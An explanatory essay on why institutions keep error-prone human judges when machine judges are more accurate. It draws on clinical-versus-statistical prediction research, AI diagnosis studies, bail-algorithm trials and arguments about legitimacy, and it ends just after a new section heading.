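# Why institutions keep error-prone human judges when machines are more accurate

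## The puzzle and the terms it needs

In several fields, institutions leave people in charge of decisions that a machine would get right more often. Baseball umpires still call balls and strikes in the American major leagues, although they get about 8% of those calls wrong. Hasday's *Accuracy and the Robot Judge* (2025) notes that even opponents of using a machine for these calls concede that it does better. Judges still decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail, although researchers quoted by Hasday calculated that a statistical rule could cut crime without jailing more people. Doctors still diagnose patients, although AI did better in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compared them on 149 primary-care cases. The best AI model scored 90.3 out of 100 for its diagnostic workup (the steps that lead to a diagnosis),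 and the physicians scored 66.9.

All three are *human judges* in the broad sense of people whose role is to decide cases for others. A person who reviews what an AI system does is also a human judge. A *machine judge* is a measuring device, statistical rule or AI model that could make the same decisions.

### The argument for replacement

The case for replacing the human judge is short:

1. The office exists to produce correct decisions.
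2. The machine judge produces more of them than the human judge.
3. Nothing else at stake outweighs the difference.

So the institution should replace the human with the machine.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion should be able to say which premise is false. The first premise has good support, at least in law. Hasday argues that American civil procedure almost always puts accuracy first, and sacrifices it only when a slight gain in accuracy would come at a disproportionate cost. Hasday also notes that legal scholars still disagree about whether taking part in one's own case has value apart from the result. If it does, courts exist for more than correct decisions, and the first premise is too narrow.

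Doubts about accuracy are objections to the second premise. Discretion is an objection to the first, because where the law permits several outcomes, part of the job is to choose among them, and there may be no single correct decision. Legitimacy, accountability and contestability are usually objections to the third premise, since an institution might lose any of these with the human judge and might accept some extra errors to keep it. The human element is also an objection to the third premise, but in sport it can be an objection to the first as well, because a game exists partly to entertain and the umpire may be part of the entertainment.

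Two other possible explanations are that people are biased against machines and that a profession is protecting its jobs. Either would explain why an institution ignores the argument, but neither would show that the argument is wrong, because neither bears on its premises.

### The terms, applied to one bail decision

Suppose a judge has a few minutes to decide whether a man accused of burglary goes home until his trial. A statistical tool rates the man a low risk. The judge jails him anyway, and his lawyer objects.

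*Accuracy* is the share of decisions that match the right answer, where a right answer exists and someone can know it. It describes a set of decisions, so the lawyer can ask only whether this one was correct. Measuring the judge's accuracy over a year would require *ground truth*, the record of right answers. That record is incomplete for this man because he was not released, so nobody could learn whether he would come back to court.

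*Legitimacy* is the right to decide for others, whether or not the decisions are correct. A judge has it because the law gives her the office, so her order binds the jail even if she has misjudged the defendant. A criminologist with a more accurate forecast cannot order his release. *Perceived legitimacy*, which surveys and experiments measure, is people's belief that a decider has this right. It can differ from legitimacy, since a defendant may despise a lawfully appointed judge or trust a tool that no legislature approved.

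*Accountability* means that someone can make an identifiable person or body explain a decision and bear consequences for it. *Contestability* means that the person affected can challenge the decision before someone able to change it. A court can have one without the other. If voters can remove a bail judge in two years, but no higher court will hear a defendant's challenge before his trial, the judge is accountable but her decision is not contestable in time to help him. Decisions are contestable without accountability if a second judge rehears any bail case the next morning, but nobody ever asks the first judge why her colleagues keep reversing her.

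*Discretion* is the power to choose among permitted outcomes, or to depart from a rule for good reason. The judge may have been able to release the man with an ankle monitor. A forecast, however good, doesn't determine which option is right, because someone must still decide how much risk justifies locking up a person who hasn't been convicted.

The *human element* is the value people place on having a person judge, apart from how well that person judges. The man may want a person to look at him before jailing him, even if he knows the tool would have sent him home.

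Now suppose the court gives the decision to the tool, and the tool correctly sends him home. It may still be unclear who authorized the tool to decide and who would answer for the decision if he fled. If the tool had rated him a high risk, he might have had nobody to argue with about the rating.

### Five ways to divide the work

The premises compare a human working alone with a machine working alone, and an institution has more choices than that. There are five basic arrangements:

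- Human alone. Major League Baseball (MLB) ran its regular season this way through 2025, although it already had the machine and, according to Hasday, used it to grade the umpires.
- Human with machine advice. In a trial from April 2026, part of the medical safety study *First, do NOHARM* (2025), 101 physicians each worked through six cases. For two of them they had a chat window to OpenAI's model GPT-5.4, and the researchers scored the answer that the physician gave.
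- Human first, with appeal to a machine. This is a *challenge system*, and MLB adopted one for 2026. The umpire makes the call, a player may dispute it, and the cameras settle the matter. MLB (2025) gives each team two challenges at the start of a game and lets it keep the ones it wins. Players won 5,686 of 10,557 in the first season, by the count in the Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026).
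- Machine first, with appeal to a human. When a lender's software turns down an online loan application with no person involved, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation generally entitles the applicant to have a person step in, and to contest the refusal.
- Machine alone. At many tennis tournaments, as Fortune (2024) reported, optical technology has taken over from the human line judges.

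Who decides last matters at least as much as who decides first. A doctor with an AI adviser can *override* it, replacing its answer with her own. She can also fall into *automation bias*, accepting its output without adequate checking. The machine is then close to working alone, even though the doctor signs the result. Appeals have a different weakness because they correct only the errors that somebody notices and can dispute. With an average of 4.35 challenges a game, most of an umpire's calls stand.

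### How researchers found the accuracy gap

The earliest comparison of human and mechanical prediction known to Grove and Meehl (1996, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*) dates from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 parolees in Illinois. For each parolee, he counted how many of 21 background factors, such as age and previous offenses, were favorable or unfavorable. Three prison psychiatrists also made forecasts. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizable fraction of cases undecided.

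Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, turned scattered results like this one into a general question in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He called a prediction "clinical" if a person combined the facts in his or her head, and "statistical" if a formula or table combined them. The facts could come from anywhere, including a psychiatrist's impressions. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both methods on the same kind of forecast. The statistical method did as well or better in all but one. He scored that one for the clinicians, but a later check of its statistics showed that it was a tie.

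In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counselors' predictions of new students' grades with those of an equation that used much less information. The counselors had an interview with each student, a personality inventory, several aptitude tests and an eight-page personal record. The equation used two numbers, a single aptitude score and the high school record. The counselors were about as accurate as the equation for women and less accurate for men.

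The figures usually cited today come from a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) covered 136 studies of human health and behavior, with forecasts ranging from diagnoses to parole violations and business failures. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average than clinicians' predictions. It was substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians were substantially more accurate in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two methods were about equally accurate.

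In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the information the formula used plus some it lacked, and the formula never had more than they did. Grove and Meehl, who published a preliminary count of the same 136 studies, looked for a field in which human judgment was reliably more accurate and found none. Training and experience made little or no difference.

This supports the second premise, but less strongly than enthusiasts sometimes claim. The formula was rarely worse than the human judges but often no better, and one could reasonably argue that other considerations outweigh an average margin of 10%. The studies also covered forecasts and diagnoses that researchers could check against some outcome. Many court decisions can't be checked this way, since no later event shows whether a judge read a contract correctly.

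The main reason a crude formula beats an expert seems to be that people are inconsistent. They give the same fact more weight on one day than on another. Lewis Goldberg showed this in 1970 with 29 clinicians who had rated personality-test profiles as psychotic or neurotic. He fitted an equation to each clinician's own ratings, so that it imitated the clinician's judgment, including the clinician's faults. Every one of the 29 equations predicted the actual diagnoses better than the clinician it imitated.

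The obvious reply is that a person can see things the formula leaves out. Meehl had raised this himself. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the movies on Friday, and then someone learns that he has just broken his leg and is in a hip cast. Nobody should trust the formula at that point. Grove and Meehl accept the example and deny that it helps clinicians much, on grounds of simple arithmetic. Take a yes-or-no forecast. Let *s* be the share of cases in which the clinician disagrees with the formula, and *h* the share of those disagreements in which the clinician turns out to be right. Where the two agree they score the same, so

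clinician's accuracy − formula's accuracy = *s* × (2*h* − 1).

The clinician is more accurate than the formula only if *h* is above one half. A clinician who departs from the formula in 20% of cases and is right in 45% of those is two percentage points less accurate overall. Since clinicians were seldom more accurate in the studies, they usually can't have been right in more than half of their disagreements with the formula.

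That argument is strong for disagreements as a whole but weaker for broken-leg cases, as Grove and Meehl admit. Many disagreements probably involve no special fact and come from the ordinary inconsistency that Goldberg found. These could hide the benefit of a smaller number of overrides that were well worth making. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds. In the meantime, they think it sensible to override seldom and only for something as plain as a hip cast.

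AI has since enabled machines to do far more than forecast from a short list of coded facts. A model can now read a patient's history and propose tests and treatment.

### Three readings of the puzzle

Institutions may have good reasons for keeping human judges. Chief Justice John Roberts argued this in his 2023 report on the federal courts. According to SCOTUSblog, he was content for machines to rule on 130-mile-an-hour serves in tennis, but said that "legal determinations often involve gray areas" that call for human judgment. He may well be right, but this doesn't by itself show that humans handle gray areas better than machines, because nobody can measure the accuracy of either when the right answer can't be established.

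Alternatively, the institutions may be mistaken. Grove and Meehl thought poor education was the biggest single cause of resistance in their own field, where many practitioners had never heard that anyone had compared human judges with machines. They also noticed a general resentment of the idea that a computer could do a person's thinking. Psychologists have since coined the term *algorithm aversion* for a preference for human judgment that persists even after people have seen the machine do better.

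The least flattering explanation is that keeping human judges serves the people who already do the judging. If 20 social workers write reports for the courts, and someone shows that two of them could do the work as well with a formula, the other 18 have reason to worry about their jobs. Pride can also lead people to resist a formula when their jobs are safe. Grove and Meehl imagine the senior partners of a law firm learning that paralegals predict an appeals court's rulings as accurately as they do.

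More than one of these can be true of the same institution. A social worker who fears for her job may also be right that the formula has missed something, so showing that she has a motive doesn't refute her objection. Grove and Meehl were hard on their opponents, but they answered 17 objections on the merits before they turned to motives.

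## Accuracy: when a machine really is the better judge

The simplest objection on the merits is that the machine isn't better. This denies the second premise of the argument for replacement, and whether it succeeds depends on what the judge has to decide. A measurement can immediately settle where a tennis ball landed. A court can find out whether a defendant will return, but only later and only if it releases him. It is harder still to settle what sentence a burglar deserves, because people who agree on all the facts may disagree about it.

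### Line calls on clay

Line calls ought to be the easiest case for machines, because the ball either touched the line or didn't, and cameras can track it. Three of the four Grand Slams, tennis's biggest tournaments, now use electronic line-calling instead of line judges. The French Open kept its line judges for 2026, and a call on May 31 revived the argument about whether it should keep them.

NBC Sports' *French Open chief Amelie Mauresmo backs human judgment after Ruud line-call controversy* describes a disputed call in Casper Ruud's fourth-round match against João Fonseca. Ruud led 8-7 in the second-set tiebreaker, one point from winning the set, when Fonseca hit a forehand down the line. A spectator shouted that it was out. The chair umpire checked the mark in the clay and ruled the ball in, but electronic tracking on television showed it out. Ruud, who lost the set and then the match,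 called the shot "marginal, either in or out."

The tournament's director, Amélie Mauresmo, defended the officials. "As of today, the machine is not 100% reliable," she said, citing what the tournament had seen at earlier clay-court events that season. Clay shifts with the weather, which makes it hard to track a ball digitally. The ball also leaves a print in the clay, which she considers more accurate than a computer's simulation of it (Pagliaro, 2026, *Mauresmo*).

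There is also evidence in favor of machine calls on clay. The men's and women's tours have added them at their own red-clay events. Pagliaro reports complaints from critics that umpires often inspect the wrong mark on a court covered with them. Alexander Zverev made a similar complaint after losing the 2024 French Open final to Carlos Alcaraz. A line judge had called an important Alcaraz serve out, but the umpire inspected a mark and reversed the call. Zverev insisted the mark was wide.

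None of this shows which method is more accurate. The television picture came from the kind of system that Mauresmo distrusts, so it can't prove the umpire wrong, and the tours may have adopted the machines for other reasons, such as cost. But Mauresmo's claim doesn't refute the second premise, because a machine can be imperfect and still better than a person. If cameras got one close call in fifty wrong and line judges got one in ten wrong, the cameras would be better judges without being "100% reliable." When reporters asked her whether the tracking system, Hawk-Eye, was more accurate than humans, she said she didn't have an answer.

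Someone could compare the machine with line judges on clay by filming a few thousand close balls with high-speed cameras and scoring both against the film. Doubts about the machine's accuracy on clay are a good reason to run that test, but until someone does, they are a weak reason to prefer line judges. French Open director Amélie Mauresmo said "we'll see" about 2027 and that the tournament would review its policy at the end of June 2026.

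### Doctors against diagnostic systems

Most diagnoses have a right answer too, although it may take a biopsy to find it. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) compares doctors with MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system from Microsoft, on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a published final diagnosis. The doctor or system sees two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model holds the case file and releases a finding only when asked for it. Every test adds to a running bill.

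MAI-DxO has a single language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, another picks tests, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The other two watch the costs and check the panel's work. Running on OpenAI's o3, the system diagnosed about 80% of the cases correctly at an average cost of $2,396. A more expensive version reached 85.5%. Twenty-one generalist physicians in the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience, attempted the 56 most recent cases. They were right 19.9% of the time at an average cost of $2,963, and the best of them reached 41%.

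The physicians were not allowed to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. This was sensible because the cases are on the internet and a doctor could have looked up the answers. But doctors at work can look things up, ask a colleague or send the patient to a specialist. Nori and colleagues ask whether such a system should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital team. They also used o3 to grade the answers, which could favor a system built on o3. But physicians who regraded a sample agreed with most of the grades, and in four of the five disagreements they thought o3 had been too strict.

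So the study strongly suggests that the machine solves rare and difficult cases better than a generalist working alone without reference works. It doesn't show that a hospital would diagnose its ordinary patients better if it replaced its doctors with the machine.

The 2026 study of 149 primary-care cases mentioned earlier, *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, is closer to ordinary practice, and the machines did better there too. Its weakness is that it tested only eight physicians, five specialists and three second-year residents, all recruited by direct outreach. They worked in one room in Warsaw for about six hours, with an independent observer there to record any departure from the rules. Eight doctors who agreed to do this may not be typical of Polish doctors, let alone of doctors elsewhere. The gap is large enough that better sampling might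 well not close it, but its exact size is uncertain.

### When one kind of error is worse

Every patient in the *New England Journal* cases was seriously ill, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a healthy person with a disease. This matters because accuracy counts all errors equally, even though a patient may care about some errors more than others.

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. A human and a machine each examine all 1,000, with the results below. The last row shows a rule that calls every patient healthy without examining anyone.

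| | Ill patients found | Ill patients missed | Healthy patients wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 80 | 20 | 90 | 89.0% |
| Machine | 60 | 40 | 18 | 94.2% |
| "Everyone is healthy" | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90.0% |

The machine makes 58 errors and the human makes 110, so the machine is more accurate. But even the useless rule is more accurate than the human. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) make the same point about crime in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in criminal courts. If fewer than 5% of the people arrested go on to reoffend, a model that never predicts a new offense is right more than 95% of the time.

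To choose between the human and the machine, someone has to decide how bad each error is. Let a missed illness cost *c* times as much as a false alarm. The human's errors then cost 20*c* + 90 and the machine's cost 40*c* + 18. The two are equal when

20*c* = 72, or *c* = 3.6.

If missing an illness is more than 3.6 times as bad as a false alarm, the human is the better choice. For a cancer that doctors can cure if they catch it early, most people would probably put the ratio far above 3.6. For a mild condition with an unpleasant treatment, it could be lower.

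Defenders of the machine can reasonably reply that its balance of errors is adjustable. Most statistical tools produce a probability, and somebody chooses the threshold above which a patient counts as ill. If the machine misses too many ill patients, its owner can lower the threshold so that it finds more of them, though it will also raise more false alarms. Suppose that at a lower threshold it finds 80 of the ill patients and wrongly flags 60 healthy ones. It now misses as many ill patients as the human does and raises fewer false alarms, so it is better whatever the value of *c*. If it had to flag 150 healthy patients to find those 80, the human would still be better at that detection rate.

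The fair comparison is therefore between the human and everything the machine can do at its different settings. Researchers plot these settings as an ROC curve, which shows the share of ill patients the machine finds against the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags, as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The human in the example, who finds 80% of the ill and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy, is a single point on the same graph. If the machine's curve passes above that point, the machine can find more of the ill for the same number of false alarms. If the curve passes below it, the human may be worth keeping, depending on the costs. A group of doctors, some more cautious than others, would make a scatter of points, and some could lie above the curve and others below it.

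A common summary is the area under the curve, which is the chance that the machine gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is perfect. It measures how well the machine ranks people but does not set the threshold. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi stress that data cannot determine the threshold, because choosing it means deciding how many errors of one kind are worth accepting to avoid one of the other.

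The reply has limits. A hospital may buy a product that gives only a yes or no, and a system that names a single disease has no obvious threshold to adjust. People can also change their own thresholds. A doctor told she is sending too many healthy patients for scans can send fewer, though probably less consistently than a machine would.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Forecasts are also difficult to assess because the judge's decision can hide whether it was right. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting this problem as a graduate student advising a company that made very small loans. The company wanted to know whether software could choose borrowers better than its loan officers. Repayment records showed who was right when the officers had approved a loan that the software would have refused, but there were no records for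 loans that the software would have approved and the officers had refused, because those loans were never made.

Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*. The "labels" are the outcomes used to score a forecast, and earlier human decisions determined which outcomes exist. This is worse than having too little data, because the missing cases differ from the others. Loan officers presumably had reasons for refusing people, some of which they never wrote down.

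After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from a patient they don't expect to recover. The patient then dies, and nobody learns whether the forecast was right. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with this by splitting the patients into two groups. Where the outcome is certain, the researchers score a model in the ordinary way. Where it isn't, the ground truth is itself a human judgment, because they rely on experts' guesses about what would have happened. They admit that these guesses are imperfect.

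Bail records have the same gap whenever a judge jailed the defendant, and there is no agreed way to fill it. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, tried five methods of filling it on court data from Pennsylvania. They warn of a feedback loop in which a system learns from past decisions, influences new ones, and shapes the data that later systems learn from.

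### The New York bail study

The best-known attempt to get around the problem is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Leskovec, Ludwig and Mullainathan. They used records of more than half a million defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, and trained an algorithm on the cases in which the judge had released the defendant. It predicted failure to appear in court from facts such as the current charge, criminal record and age, using a series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it.

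Their way around the missing outcomes relied on the fact that New York assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and that some judges were much more lenient than others. The core of the method is easiest to follow with invented numbers:

1. A lenient judge and a strict judge each see 1,000 defendants. Because the assignment is random, the two groups are alike. The lenient judge releases 900 and the strict judge releases 800.
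2. Of the lenient judge's 900, 90 fail to appear. Researchers know what every one of the 900 did.
3. The algorithm ranks those 900 by risk. The researchers strike out the 100 it ranks highest, as if a court had jailed them, which leaves 800.
4. They count the failures among the remaining 800. If 40 of the 90 were among those struck out, 50 are left. If the strict judge's 800 included 75 failures, the algorithm chose better than she did.

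The comparison involves no guesses about outcomes, because the lenient judge released everyone in the count. But it doesn't show whether the algorithm would have been right to release any of the 100 people whom even the lenient judge jailed. The result is also partly due to the lenient judge, who had already screened out those 100 before the algorithm ranked anyone.

To estimate what would happen if the algorithm made every decision, the researchers had to guess how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. They first assumed that these defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded facts. That could make the algorithm look better than it is, since a judge may have jailed someone because of something missing from the records, such as a gang tattoo, an example Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers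 therefore ran the simulation under several assumptions about how much such hidden facts mattered.

"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions", a study of bail decisions in New York City, estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without changing the number of people jailed, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. A city couldn't get both reductions in full. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court. That makes the figures less dramatic but probably more trustworthy, because courts record missed hearings reliably, while many crimes are never reported to the police.

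According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the study also found that judges were most likely to release a high-risk defendant if the current charge was minor, and that they treated low-risk defendants as dangerous if the charge was serious. Stricter judges jailed extra people from all levels of risk rather than focusing on the riskiest. A model trained only to imitate the judges did better than they did, as Goldberg had found with clinicians.

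### Whether the judges wanted something else

Critics can object that the algorithm outperformed judges on a measure the judges weren't trying to optimize. A judge might release a man who is fairly likely to miss his hearing because jail would cost him his job and leave his children without a parent. If only missed hearings count, his release looks like a mistake. Researchers call this the *omitted payoff problem*, because the score leaves out something the decision-maker values.

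Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study bail partly because the law told these judges to consider only the defendant's risk, whereas a sentencing judge may also consider punishment and deterrence. They also checked some of the other aims that judges were most likely to have. The algorithm's gains remained when the researchers took account of defendants' jobs and marriages, and it could achieve them while reducing racial disparities. These checks only partly answer the objection that judges consider more than risk, because judges may pursue aims that the law doesn't give them and that leave no trace in the data.

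Rambachan (2024) later analyzed the same data with weaker assumptions about what the judges wanted. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, in this analysis, at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Replacing their decisions with a statistical rule where those mistakes occurred gave better results than leaving every decision to people. Whether replacing all the decisions improved results depended on how one weighed jailing against misconduct. So the evidence is stronger for correcting particular human mistakes than for having a machine make every decision.

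### A trial that favored the judge

The strongest evidence against the machine in bail cases comes from a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used risk score. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzes interim data from the trial. The PSA adds up points for a defendant's age and past record, and a local formula turns the result into a recommendation. In a random half of 1,891 cases, the judge saw the recommendation before deciding whether to require cash bail or release the defendant on a signed promise to return.

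The trial never let the PSA decide anything alone, but researchers can still work out what it would have recommended in every case. In the 943 cases where the judge didn't see the recommendation, the two disagreed in 284:

- In 195 cases, the judge released the defendant on a promise and the PSA would have required cash. The outcomes show who was right.
- In 89 cases, the judge required cash and the PSA would not have. Nobody knows what these defendants would have done on a promise alone.

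The 89 unknown outcomes do not always prevent a comparison. New violent crime occurred in about 5% of cases in the trial, which would be about 47 of these 943. Suppose all 47 were among the 195 defendants whom the judge released, and the PSA was right about all 89 unknown outcomes. The PSA would then have been right in at most 136 disagreements and the judge in at least 148, so the judge predicted violence better even under the assumptions most favorable to the PSA. Ben-Michael and colleagues used a more refined version of this reasoning, which combines both halves of the trial to narrow the range of possible answers.

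They found that the PSA alone would have required cash from many more people who would have behaved well without it. The result was clearest for violent crime, but the PSA's recommendation also covers missed hearings and other offenses, so judging it on violent crime alone is a harsh test. Llama 3, an open-weight language model from Meta that was current in 2024, was also harsher and less accurate than the judge when given the same facts about each defendant.

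The researchers then asked how the choice depends on how bad each kind of error is. For missed hearings, they preferred the judge once needless cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed hearing. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35, so they preferred the judge even if needless cash bail was only about a third as bad as a violent crime. Below these ratios, the results were inconclusive. The researchers did not clearly favor the PSA at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

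The difference from the New York result may be partly due to the threshold. Kleinberg and colleagues compared their algorithm with judges at the same rate of jailing. In Wisconsin, the PSA's recommendation called for cash bail in 36.5% of the 943 cases and the judge required it in 25.2%, so the PSA would be expected to produce more false alarms even if it ranked defendants as well as the judge did. But a stricter threshold should also miss fewer offenders, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found no clear drop. The PSA may also be a cruder tool than the New York algorithm. In a review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, the area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, which is useful but far from perfect. The Wisconsin judge may also have been unusually good.

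For bail, then, the second premise is true of some machines and some judges. A court relying on it would have to test its own tool against its own judges, at a threshold it is willing to defend. It would also have to remember that when a released defendant commits a crime, the error becomes public, but a defendant whom the court jailed needlessly has no way to prove it. D'Amour notices the same imbalance in lending, where the lender loses money on a bad loan and the applicant is harmed by a wrong refusal.

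### When the right answer is in dispute

In sentencing, even complete data wouldn't be enough to settle whether a machine is the better judge. In 2003 Virginia introduced a risk score to help judges pick out low-risk offenders who could stay out of prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a simulation by Stevenson and Doleac (2024) of what would have happened if judges had always followed the score's recommendations. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but slightly more would have reoffended.

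Records of who reoffended can show whether the score predicted correctly, but not whether the state should accept a little more crime for a lot less prison, or whether a particular burglar deserves two years or three. Chief Justice Roberts's "gray areas" are mostly questions like the last two.

People who favor machines can still point to inconsistency. Studies of asylum and immigration courts have found extreme differences between judges who received their cases at random. If one judge grants most claims and another refuses most claims from similar applicants, then many of the results depend on which judge heard the case. Unless the law permits either answer in those cases, some of the decisions must be wrong, even if nobody can tell which. Researchers can therefore measure inconsistency without knowing the right answer in any case, and a machine that treats like cases alike would remove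 it.

Consistency is an advantage, but it is not the same as accuracy. A rule that refused every asylum claim would be perfectly consistent. To show that a machine decides asylum cases better than people do, someone would first have to define a good decision and persuade those who disagree with the definition. Anyone who claims that human judges are better would have to do the same.

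## Legitimacy: the right to decide and being accepted

Even if everyone agreed that a machine decided bail cases better than judges do, a defendant could still ask what gives the machine the right to jail him. A defendant who raises this objection accepts the second premise of the argument for replacement but rejects the third.

People who object that a machine has no right to decide often mix this with a different objection, that the public wouldn't accept a machine. In *Even If Technology Gets Every Call Right—Something Still Feels Wrong*, for example, the American judge Schlegel discusses Wimbledon's replacement of its line judges and argues that a human presence gives decisions their legitimacy. His evidence is that some players distrusted the machine's calls and had nobody to argue with. This is evidence about perceived legitimacy, which the right to decide doesn't require, since a judge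 may have the right to protect an unpopular minority with almost no public support.

### When a fair procedure is enough

The philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), distinguished three ways in which a procedure can relate to a fair result:

- In *perfect procedural justice*, there is an independent standard for the right result and a procedure that is sure to reach it. If several people want equal shares of a cake, the one who cuts it takes the last piece.
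- In *imperfect procedural justice*, there is a standard but no procedure that always meets it. A criminal trial should convict only the guilty, but even a well-run trial sometimes convicts an innocent person.
- In *pure procedural justice*, there is no independent standard. Whatever comes out of a fair procedure is fair, as when gamblers make a series of fair bets, provided that they really did carry out the procedure.

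When people divide a cake, the procedure matters only because it produces equal slices, so a machine that cut equal slices would do just as well. In a trial, even a wrong verdict binds the prison until a court overturns it, because a trial would settle nothing if people obeyed only the verdicts they agreed with. But this reasoning applies to any procedure the community has authorized, so it doesn't show that a human has to run it.

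A pure procedure may not need a judge. On December 1, 1969, American officials drew 366 capsules, each containing a birth date, to decide the order in which the army would call up young men during the Vietnam War. Nobody assessed who ought to go. The result was legitimate because the law allowed a lottery and every man supposedly had the same chance. Statisticians soon noticed that men born late in the year had received too many of the early places, apparently because the officials hadn't mixed the capsules properly. The complaint was serious because only a fair draw could make the result fair.

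Some close legal cases may be similar, if the law really permits either answer. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an April 2026 lecture in which Eric Posner, a law professor, said he wanted a person and not a language model to flip the coin in such a case, "so we can argue about it." A coin is equally fair whoever flips it, so his reason must be that he wants to be able to question the decider afterwards. That concerns accountability and contestability more than the right to decide.

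### The argument from authority

The legitimacy objection needs something stronger than a preference for people. It can be set out as follows:

1. A coercive decision is legitimate only if it comes from an authority that the people it binds can accept.
2. Such authority runs through people whom voters elect or officials appoint.
3. A machine cannot hold it.

So the coercive decisions of a machine are not legitimate.

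This applies to bail and sentencing. It doesn't apply to most diagnoses, because a patient can usually refuse treatment, and it hardly applies to tennis, because players accept the rules when they enter a tournament.

"Can accept" has to mean that people could reasonably accept the authority. If it meant that they actually do, legitimacy would depend on public opinion, and a judge who protected an unpopular minority would lose her legitimacy. Reasonable acceptance is a plausible standard, but it doesn't by itself favor humans, because a defendant could reasonably accept a bail algorithm that had a good record of releasing low-risk people.

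The claim that authority passes from some people to others describes courts reasonably well. Voters elect a legislature, the legislature creates a court, and a governor appoints the judge. It is much less clear that authority can pass only to people. A legislature can authorize a speed camera, and few drivers would call a fine illegitimate merely because no police officer saw the car.

Defenders of human judges can answer that a speed camera only measures, because elected people have already chosen the speed limit and the fine. A sentencing machine would have to weigh a burglar's record against his remorse, which nobody has done in advance. The difference between measuring and choosing is real, but legislatures regularly delegate choices to agencies and judges. A legislature could also make the choice itself and leave the machine to apply it. The Public Safety Assessment, the bail score from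 the Wisconsin trial, is only a sum of points. If legislators voted on the points and on the score at which a court must release someone, the tool's decisions would follow from their votes more directly than a judge's do.

A machine's output could bind people if officials with authority act on it, even though the machine itself probably can't hold authority today, since it can't take an oath or be a citizen. The capsules in the draft lottery held no authority either, because it belonged to Congress and to the officials who acted on the draw. The argument that a machine's decisions can't bind people because it lacks authority therefore fails, unless someone can show that officials who adopt those decisions as their own are no longer really governing.

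### Danaher's reply

In *The threat of algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher (2016) uses "algocracy" to mean a system in which algorithms limit people's chances to take part in public decisions and to understand them. He models his argument on David Estlund's discussion of epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Estlund thinks that even if some policies are better than others, and some people know which, it doesn't follow that those people should rule. He asks the would-be expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In his view, knowing the answer doesn't give anyone authority over people who could reasonably refuse to be governed by them.

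Danaher puts algorithms in the expert's place. They may well reach better decisions, but if citizens can't follow how, they have to live under decisions whose grounds they can't assess. He distinguishes this opacity from secrecy. A government can end secrecy by publishing the formula, but people still can't understand an opaque system after they have seen it. A vote in the legislature doesn't solve this problem, since the legislators wouldn't understand what they had authorized either.

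He considers both resisting such systems and accommodating them, and expects neither to succeed without risking other things people value about collective decisions. Resistance means giving up whatever the algorithms do better. Accommodation might mean human review, or tools that make a system easier to understand, but a reviewer who can't understand the system can judge little except its output.

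The reply has no force against speed cameras or a points score that anyone can add up, but it is much stronger against a large neural network. Language models are an awkward case because they write out reasons in plain English, which makes them look easy to understand. Posner warned in his lecture that those reasons may not be what produced the decision. He also sees a gap between how human judges justify their rulings in public and how they reach them.

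Juries are a harder problem for Danaher. In American and English criminal trials they give no reasons for their verdicts, yet few people consider those verdicts illegitimate, so opacity alone does not seem to destroy legitimacy. Juries seem to keep their legitimacy through participation, since the jurors are ordinary citizens and the defendant's lawyer has had a chance to persuade them. The legal theorist Lon Fuller thought that adjudication was defined by the affected person's chance to present evidence and reasoned arguments for a decision in his favor.

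The objection about participation is therefore the stronger part of Danaher's reply, and it applies to different machines than the objection about opacity. Nothing a defendant's lawyer says can change the total of a points score, even though the scoring is transparent, while a language model's answer can change in response to the lawyer's argument, even though the model is opaque. The case against a machine is strongest when it would make choices that no elected person has made, and citizens could neither follow nor influence how it makes them.

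### Why the losing side cares about procedure

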